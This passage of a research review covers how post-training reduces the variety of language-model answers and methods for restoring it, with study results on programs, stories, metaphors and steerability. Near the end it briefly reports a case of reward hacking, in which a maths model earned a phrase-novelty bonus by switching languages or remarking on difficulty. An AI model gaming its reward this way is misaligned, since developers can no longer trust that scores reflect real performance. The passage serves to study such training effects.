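On the open-ended programming tasks, models with every kind of post-training produced more distinct working programs than base models did. Reinforcement learning models also outperformed SFT models by about 2.5 standard deviations, while DPO's smaller advantage over SFT was not statistically significant. Shypula and colleagues compared models only within the same training family, so their comparison of reinforcement learning with SFT uses Tulu 3 models, whose last training stage is RLVR. It doesn't show that classical RLHF has the same benefit.

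Among only the programs that worked, the reinforcement learning models repeated themselves more than the SFT models. They can still produce more distinct working programs in total, because more of their programs work. For example, an SFT model might write 12 working programs out of 32, nine of which do different things. If a model trained further with RLVR writes 24 working programs and 12 of them differ, it repeats itself more often but still produces three more distinct programs.

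The creative writing test used 100 story prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. The table gives the scores, out of 100, for Llama 3.1 8B and models derived from it when the prompt contained no examples.

| Model | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Variety, weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 10 |
| Tulu after SFT | 59 | 60 | 20 |
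| Tulu after DPO | 89 | 31 | 18 |
| Tulu after RLVR | 91 | 25 | 19 |
| Meta's Instruct | 37 | 48 | 6 |

SFT doubled the base model's weighted score, because quality rose a lot and variety fell only a little. DPO then raised quality much further but halved variety, leaving the weighted score about the same. The SFT models beat their base models in 11 of 12 comparisons across both model generations, both sizes and all three prompt styles, so SFT's advantage over the base models is well supported for the Tulu models.

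The evidence that preference-tuned models also beat SFT models is much weaker for stories. Shypula and colleagues report large, statistically significant advantages for both DPO and reinforcement learning. But in the scores they publish for individual models, DPO beats SFT in only six of 12 comparisons, and RLVR in four of nine. The average differences are close to zero or slightly favour SFT. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models also scored below their base models in all six comparisons, partly because of surprisingly low quality ratings, which may reflect a problem with the prompts. The details of how a model is trained evidently matter as much as which training stage it has gone through.

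The ranking also depends on how heavily the score weighs quality. The quality of both stories in a pair counts, so doubling the quality of every story quadruples the score. The averages in the table suggest that if quality counted only once, the SFT model would lead clearly and the RLVR model would do no better than the base model.

The choice of judge also matters, because a language model that rates stories for quality may mark down the unusual ones that a few readers would value. In West and Potts's contests, people recognised the base model's poems as the most original but mostly preferred others. A quality threshold based on preference would have removed some of the base model's poems before anyone measured their variety.

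### Several views in one answer

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), Lake and colleagues argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity occurs because tuned models stop giving irrelevant and unhelpful answers. They also argue that tuned models write longer answers, so a single answer can contain views that a base model would spread over several answers.

The terms in the title describe two ways of representing a range of opinion. A model has *distributional* pluralism if its answers, taken together, split the way people's opinions do. It has *Overton* pluralism if each answer presents the range of reasonable views. To tell the two apart, Lake and colleagues had a language model label each response as yes, no, both or other, with "other" covering responses that don't answer the question.

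Suppose eight people ask whether a city should ban cars from its centre. A base model might argue for a ban three times, argue against it three times and go off topic twice. A tuned model might give all eight people the arguments on both sides. Because its answers are almost identical, any measure that compares them will show a collapse in diversity. But all eight people see both sides, which none of them would with the base model.

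Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in metaphors about time. Their models compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors. Most of the variety was therefore within individual answers, and comparing answers with one another largely misses it.

This defence works when a reader wants information or arguments, but less well for art, because a story can't end both happily and unhappily without becoming a different kind of story. A list of ten metaphors is useful to a writer looking for ideas, but it isn't a poem. Even for arguments, a balanced summary may leave out the more radical positions that a base model would have defended at length in some of its answers.

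### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because studies count different things. For example, a hypothetical base model might give 16 different answers, only four of them good, while a tuned model gives 16 good answers with repeats, only six of them distinct. The base model would score higher in a study that counts distinct answers, and the tuned model would score higher in one that counts distinct good answers.

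| What one counts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 16 | 6 |
| Good answers | 4 | 16 |
| Different good answers | 4 | 6 |
| Share of good answers that are distinct | 100% | 38% |

Mohammadi's study and West and Potts's study mostly measured something like the first row, and Shypula and colleagues' main score resembles the third. Their separate test of working programs corresponds to the last row, where the less heavily tuned model again does better. Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of correct answers in Olmo 3 also corresponds to the last row, and they found some real narrowing on most tasks.

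The number of samples also matters, as it does for pass@k. With 160 answers instead of 16, the base model might produce 40 different good answers, while the tuned model might still produce six. Shypula and colleagues found an advantage for tuned models with 32 outputs per task, but it could shrink or reverse with thousands. The base model's extra good answers would help only users who can tell them from the bad ones.

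A trade-off between creativity and reliability isn't mathematically necessary, but current training methods often produce one. DPO made stories better but less varied. In the number and game tasks, outputs became less varied without any benefit.

### Stories and metaphors from current models

Most people now use commercial models whose base versions are not public. Researchers can measure how similar these models' answers are, but can't compare them with answers from the same models before post-training.

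In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the best-known study of this kind, Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They also found that the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight different models. If each model had a distinct style, all 50 might have come from one model.

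Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of the original study's models and found that they were, if anything, more concentrated than two equal clusters. About 90 per cent compared time to a river, only 3 per cent compared it to weaving, and the rest made many rarer comparisons. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested on newer models, so the example exaggerates how alike answers are in general. They add that if answers carried no trace of which model wrote them, the 50 most similar would come from about 22 models. The observed number, eight, lies between the two extremes, and nobody knows what number to expect from 25 truly different writers.

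Neither study compared models with people, but Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) did so for fiction in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum, each with stories of 200 to 300 words by different people, and had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, write stories for the same prompts. In each comparison, a judge chose which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. People judged 100 of these, and an automatic method that agreed with them 82 per cent of the time judged more than 50,000.

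For most of the larger models, when one of the two candidate stories came from the same model as the reference story, it was the closer match 80 to 90 per cent of the time. When people wrote both the reference and one candidate, the human candidate was the closer match only 31 per cent of the time, so a person's story was usually more like a model's than like another person's.

This apparent paradox is what one would expect if models write average stories. If human stories were points scattered around the edge of a circle, with the models' stories at the centre, a human story would be closer to the models' stories than to another random human story in two thirds of cases. Thennal D K and Hatzel similarly conclude that the leading models converge on a generic "mean" narrative, which resembles individual human stories but lacks the range of a group of human authors.

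The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets two stories by one model against stories by two different people, and one person writing twice for the same prompt might also repeat themselves. But when the human judges compared a model's story with one by a different model and one by a person, they found the other model's story closer 91 per cent of the time. Different models' stories are therefore more alike than different people's, at least on this forum, though that figure comes from only 28 comparisons.

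### Why RLHF can't take the blame for sameness across companies

The data don't show that RLHF made these models alike. To measure what post-training contributes, researchers would need to check whether the answers from each company's base model were already alike. Thennal D K and Hatzel included three stages of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, and the SFT model repeated itself less than the DPO and RLVR models. But they left out the base model because it failed to write coherent stories, and none of the three stages is classical RLHF.

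Several other causes could make models from different companies converge. Their pretraining data overlap, because much of it comes from the same web. For example, the Llama base models already leaned towards the number 7. If two companies' training recipes each amplified such a shared leaning, their models would give the same answer without either company copying the other. SFT data can also spread one model's habits, because developers often train on answers written by other companies' models. Companies may also hire raters with similar tastes, which is the only one of these causes that works through preference training.

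Qiu and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 is the closest thing to a controlled test. The two families' answers became more similar in meaning after DPO, which suggests that preference training can make different models' answers more alike. However, both families come from the Allen Institute, and the comparison began after SFT, so it doesn't show how alike the base models were or whether answers would also converge between models from two companies that share less.

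### Which model suits which task

A tuned model is the better choice for tasks with one correct answer and for users who will read only one response. It is also better for most creative requests, such as a birthday poem or a short story for a general audience, because readers tend to prefer its typical output. It also suits questions about contested topics if the reader wants the main arguments in one place.

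A base model is worth trying when the user wants many attempts, values surprise and is willing to discard most of the results. Examples include finding one strange line for a poem and Karpathy's list of invented Pokémon names. The evidence for poetry is limited, but it agrees with the larger body of results on variety. SFT models are a reasonable compromise because they follow instructions and, in West and Potts's tests, usually stayed closer to the base model than other tuned models did.

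A tuned model produces more distinct working programs per batch of 32 than a base model. If a program can check the results, a small model may be even more efficient, since Shypula and colleagues found that models with around 500 million parameters often produced the most distinct programs relative to their size.

Base models also did best at picking a random number and at games where predictable play is a disadvantage, but even the best fell well short of a perfectly random player. An assistant that can run code should use a random-number generator instead.

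## Ways of getting variety back

Users can try to get more varied answers from a tuned model by changing the temperature or the prompt. Developers can also change the training, which is more expensive but can make the model more likely to give answers it would otherwise almost never give.

### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature flattens a model's token probabilities without changing their order. This restores variety if the good alternatives are still fairly likely. If training has pushed them close to zero, a higher temperature also raises the probabilities of thousands of useless tokens that are about as unlikely.

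Suppose a tuned model gives its most likely next token a probability of 99.9 per cent and one good alternative 0.01 per cent. The remaining 0.09 per cent is split equally among 50,000 tokens that make no sense in this context.

| Temperature | Favourite | Good alternative | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 1.5 | 74.3% | 0.16% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 0.13% | 86.9% |

The good alternative doesn't reach 0.2 per cent at any temperature. At a temperature of 1.5, a quarter of the tokens are already nonsense, so the text would become incoherent within a few words. Janus's attempts to vary text-davinci-002's answers failed in much the same way. Sampling only from the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 90 per cent of the probability, as many programs do, doesn't help here. Making this cut before applying the temperature leaves only the most likely token, while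 making it afterwards keeps the good alternative but also most of the nonsense.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues proposed *verbalized sampling*, which changes only the prompt, as a remedy for typicality bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities". The model might give one joke a probability of 0.35, another 0.25 and so on, and a program then picks one joke at random, weighted by these probabilities.

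Asking for a list can bring variety back, because a model that always tells the same joke when asked for one has to write different jokes when asked for five. The tuned models that West and Potts tested produced more varied random numbers when they wrote them in a row than one at a time.

The benefit may therefore come from the list rather than the probabilities. Using a set of simple questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers. The table gives the percentage of possible answers that each model's lists covered.

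| Maximum length of list | Llama 8B, plain | Llama 8B, verbalized | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 44 | 48 | 44 |
| 100 | 92 | 89 | 93 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 92 |

The plain request did better in every row. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the paper tested each with and without the request for probabilities. With lists of up to 100 answers, adding the request changed coverage by between −6 and +6 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt, so asking for probabilities can help but not reliably.

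Good coverage of the possible answers to simple questions is weak evidence that the fifth joke on a list will be funny. The stated probabilities are also generated text, and may not match how often the model would give each answer. Someone who sends the same request 16 times may get 16 similar lists.

### Whether a prompt can recover a suppressed view

Prompting works only if the model can still produce the missing answers on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this by training models towards one side of a disagreement. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. For each of six values, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each side, on about half the questions and tested them on the rest.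 Commercial post-training combines many aims, so the size of the effects doesn't carry over to ordinary assistants.

They call a question *steerable* if the model picks either side when the prompt tells it to. They also asked the models to answer in their own words, and a language model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully takes the requested side. The table shows how Llama 3.1's results changed during SFT.

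| SFT updates | Steerable multiple-choice questions | Rating when asked for the untrained side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 5.12 |

By the end of training, the model chose the trained side on every multiple-choice question when the prompt was neutral, and on nearly every one when the prompt asked for the other side. In free text, it still leaned towards the side the prompt asked for. The multiple-choice figures therefore greatly overstate how much of the model's ability to take the requested side is lost for someone who asks open questions. Training used only multiple-choice questions, so part of the loss may be tied to that format. There was also a smaller loss in free text, even though the model had no free-text training.

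Dierking and colleagues found similar shifts with the other methods. DPO moved GPT-4.1 mini's default answers almost completely to the trained side at every setting. The parameter $\beta$ limits how far DPO moves the model. Steerability stayed above 80 per cent when $\beta$ was 2 but fell below 25 per cent when it was 0.05. In the RLHF runs, which used a learned reward model, the final Llama 3.1 models chose the trained side 52 per cent of the time with a KL penalty weight of 0.2 and 90 per cent of the time with a weight of 0.02. Even when a quarter of the preference labels favoured the other side, the models trained with the lightest penalty chose the trained side 93 per cent of the time.

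A heavier KL penalty did not preserve steerability in free text. The average rating for following instructions in either direction fell from 6.28 to between 4.30 and 5.50, and ended lower with a penalty weight of 0.1 (4.31) than with 0.001 (5.38). The length of training affected steerability more than the strength of the penalty did.

The researchers then trained the one-sided SFT models to identify which answer matched a description of either value. After this, 95 per cent of questions were steerable again, while the models still chose the trained side on 90 per cent of neutral prompts. The one-sided training had evidently not erased the opposite view, although it had stopped the multiple-choice prompts from bringing it out. The new training questions were worded much like the steering prompts, which may have made the recovery look more complete than it was. The extra training also damaged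 some models' writing, and in one of the 12 runs only 21 per cent of the final free-text answers were valid. Each setting was run only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

Prompting can't always recover what training suppressed, then, at least after training as one-sided as this. A little more training sometimes can.

### SFT losses that keep alternatives alive

Ordinary SFT uses a cross-entropy loss, which takes probability from every token except the demonstrated one. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loss called GEM that takes it mainly from the most likely competitors. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the demonstration uses the third. Cross-entropy changes their scores in proportion to −0.40, −0.30, +0.80 and −0.10. The simplest version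 of GEM lowers only the first token's score, and it stops changing the scores once the demonstrated token is the most likely.

The version used in practice is gentler. It computes the changes from a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, which gives −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06 in this example, so the rarest token loses less. With enough training on varied data, the model should approach

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)^{b}$$

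where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations and $b$ is a setting that the researchers fixed at 0.7. If nine in ten demonstrations are lists and one in ten is a letter, cross-entropy aims for a split of 90 to 10 and GEM for one of 82 to 18.

For Llama 3.1 8B, GEM raised the entropy of the output distribution from 0.42 to 0.76. Two common alternatives, weight decay and adding noise to the inputs, left it almost unchanged. On HumanEval, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 75.5 to 82.5 per cent, while the single-attempt score barely changed (32.7 and 32.6). GEM also reduced forgetting. The model's average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points during SFT, compared with 1.5 under cross-entropy.

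Klypa and Cherednichenko later proved that GEM's training steps are the same as those of cross-entropy applied to a temperature-scaled copy of the model. In theory, GEM therefore ends up where an ordinary SFT model would be with its temperature raised to about 1.4. They argue that the two differ in practice because SFT training stops well before it reaches that point.

They also compared GEM with other losses, including their own, TOFU, which combines GEM with extra weight on tokens the model hasn't learned yet. Focal loss uses only the extra weight, and λ-PR is an earlier loss designed to trade quality against diversity. The table shows the results for OLMo-2-13B, one of their purely pretrained models. Overlap, from 0 to 100, measures how many words and phrases answers to the same prompt share, so lower scores mean more varied answers. A language model rated quality out of 5.

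| Training | Stories: overlap | Stories: quality | Short instructions: overlap | Short instructions: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

On stories, TOFU brought the overlap back to the base model's level and kept about four fifths of the improvement in quality. On short instructions, where quality had improved less, it undid about three quarters of the increase in overlap but kept only three fifths of the improvement. λ-PR produced the most varied wording but the worst text, worse even than the base model's. Shared phrases don't show whether two stories have the same plot, but TOFU also came first on NoveltyBench, a test that groups answers by meaning.

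The loss of accuracy can be larger in maths. On GSM8K, the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once rose from 81.7 to 88.0 per cent under TOFU, but its average success rate dropped from 60.1 to 46.8 per cent, so a student who reads one answer would be noticeably less likely to get a correct one. Klypa and Cherednichenko say that average success rates under TOFU "remain stagnant or slightly decline". That fits the same model's results on the Minerva problems, where the share solved at least once rose from 30.9 to 38.6 per cent and the average success rate slipped from 15.1 to 14.7, but not its results on GSM8K.

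Klypa and Cherednichenko leave open whether the extra variety survives later reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) is somewhat encouraging. It trains models so that users can steer sampling towards different kinds of answer. It reports that this preserved diversity during reinforcement learning on maths and code, whereas diversity collapsed in models that started from standard SFT.

### Rewarding answers for being different

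Preference training can reward variety directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) keeps DPO's loss but changes how developers choose the training pairs. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The most unusual high-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and the most typical low-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. For example, if four of eight coffee jokes score well and three of those four are about needing caffeine, the other one becomes the preferred answer.

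*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus to the reward in classical RLHF with PPO. A small extra network predicts how each new token will change the language model's internal representation of the text, and the bonus grows with the prediction error. The model's top choice of token gets no bonus. The network learns during training, so the bonus for an initially surprising choice shrinks as that choice becomes common.

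When Gemma 2B summarised Reddit posts, the average embedding distance between its answers to the same prompt was 0.46 after SFT, 0.30 after ordinary RLHF and 0.33 after RLHF with the curiosity bonus. Across four small models, the bonus recovered 6 to 18 per cent of the distance lost to RLHF for summaries and 17 to 48 per cent for general instructions. Variety of wording recovered more and sometimes exceeded the SFT model's. Reward scores fell by 0.03 at most and often rose. Those scores came from the same reward model used in training, but GPT-4 also rated the curiosity-trained models slightly higher than the ordinary RLHF models on a separate chat benchmark. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their models are generally still less varied than SFT models.

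They also raised the KL penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.075 for Gemma 2B, which increased diversity and lowered the reward. Kirk and colleagues' odd finding that heavier penalties reduced diversity may therefore be specific to their set-up.

A bonus for surprising tokens can reward a new wording of an old idea. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, avoid this with a classifier that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. Their method, Darling, samples several answers and multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

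In their example, a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining two jokes each have a diversity of 1. If all four have a quality score of 0.9, the reward is 0.6 for each "bug" joke and 0.9 for each of the others. A model trained with ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from this group because the quality scores are equal. Darling makes the two rarer jokes more likely and the "bug" jokes less likely. An original but bad joke, with a quality score of 0.1, would still get a reward of only 0.1.

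The next table compares the methods on models that started as Meta's Instruct versions of Llama. Quality is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Variety is NoveltyBench's count of answers with different meanings, out of ten.

| Training | 8B: quality | 8B: variety | 70B: quality | 70B: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct model) | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
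| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 43.5% | 4.34 | – | – |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Diverse Preference Optimization kept most of the 8B model's variety but improved quality less than GRPO did. Darling did best on both variety and quality at both model sizes. It also beat GRPO on both measures when Li and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.2, so its effect was not just the same as raising the temperature.

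Part of Darling's lead in quality comes from a separate change, though. GRPO normally divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, and Darling does not. Without this step, the 8B model's quality under ordinary GRPO rose to 52.6 per cent, which cuts Darling's lead from 6.4 points to 2.6. GRPO's variety stayed low at 2.28, so the difference in variety remains. Darling's variety scores may be inflated, however, because its classifier learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's.

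Competition maths provides a more independent test, and there Darling's reward for different solutions improved reliability as well as variety. Qwen3-4B-Base solved an average of 26.9 per cent of problems in one attempt after Darling, compared with 23.4 per cent after GRPO. Within 128 attempts, it solved 61.0 per cent after Darling and 53.4 per cent after GRPO.

On a set of hard prompts, the 8B model did slightly worse with Darling than with GRPO, winning 31.1 per cent of the time against 33.9 per cent, a difference close to the margin of error. One published example suggests that Darling may also make a model follow instructions less closely. A user asks for the name of one shop for a leather wallet and says there is no need to explain the choice. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times out of four. The Darling model suggests Fossil, Bellroy and Coach, with Bellroy twice, but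 adds long justifications.

The choice of diversity measure matters because the model will learn to exploit the measure's weaknesses. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a count of unusual four-token phrases, the maths model earned the bonus by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its single-attempt score was slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO.

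Developers who want a particular balance of views can set that balance themselves. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to the RLHF objective, which grows as the mix of views in the model's answers moves away from a chosen target $q$. For a single prompt, the ideal share of each view $s$ is then

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\; q(s)^{a}$$

where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the weight on the new penalty. If ordinary RLHF would split two views 95 to 5 and the target is an even split, $a = 0.5$ gives 81 to 19. The method leaves the probabilities of answers *within* each view in the same proportions as RLHF does, so a model could present both sides of an argument and still word each side the same way every time. In two preliminary tests, training moved the mix of views closer to the target on one value while increasing the reward on another.

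### Combining a base model with a tuned one

A base model could write many varied drafts, and a tuned model could then pick the best or revise them. There is much less evidence for this than for the training methods. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites one paper on the idea, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), but the closest results in this report come from experiments that pair a varied generator with a separate selector.

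In the GEM experiments, for example, an SFT model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and a reward model chose one. The chosen answers beat GPT-4's 3.1 percentage points more often when the SFT model was trained with GEM instead of cross-entropy, and the GEM model needed about half as many samples to match the cross-entropy model's result. Extra variety can therefore improve quality when a selector picks the answer. But these models had already been through SFT, so they wrote far fewer incoherent drafts than a base model would.

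How well repeated sampling from a base model works depends largely on how accurately the selector separates good drafts from bad ones. Suppose five of 100 drafts are good, and the selector accepts 80 per cent of good drafts and 10 per cent of bad ones. It keeps four good drafts and nine or ten bad ones, so a person still has to read about 14 to find the four. Repeated sampling works so well for code because unit tests reject nearly all the bad drafts.

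For poems and stories, a tuned selector may also discard the drafts that made the base model worth using, since readers' preferences in West and Potts's study were almost unrelated to originality. Similarly, a tuned model that revises a strange draft may turn it into the poem it would have written anyway, much as text-davinci-002 returned to its usual ending after janus's edits. A direct test would have readers compare the base model's drafts before and after revision, rating originality separately from overall preference.
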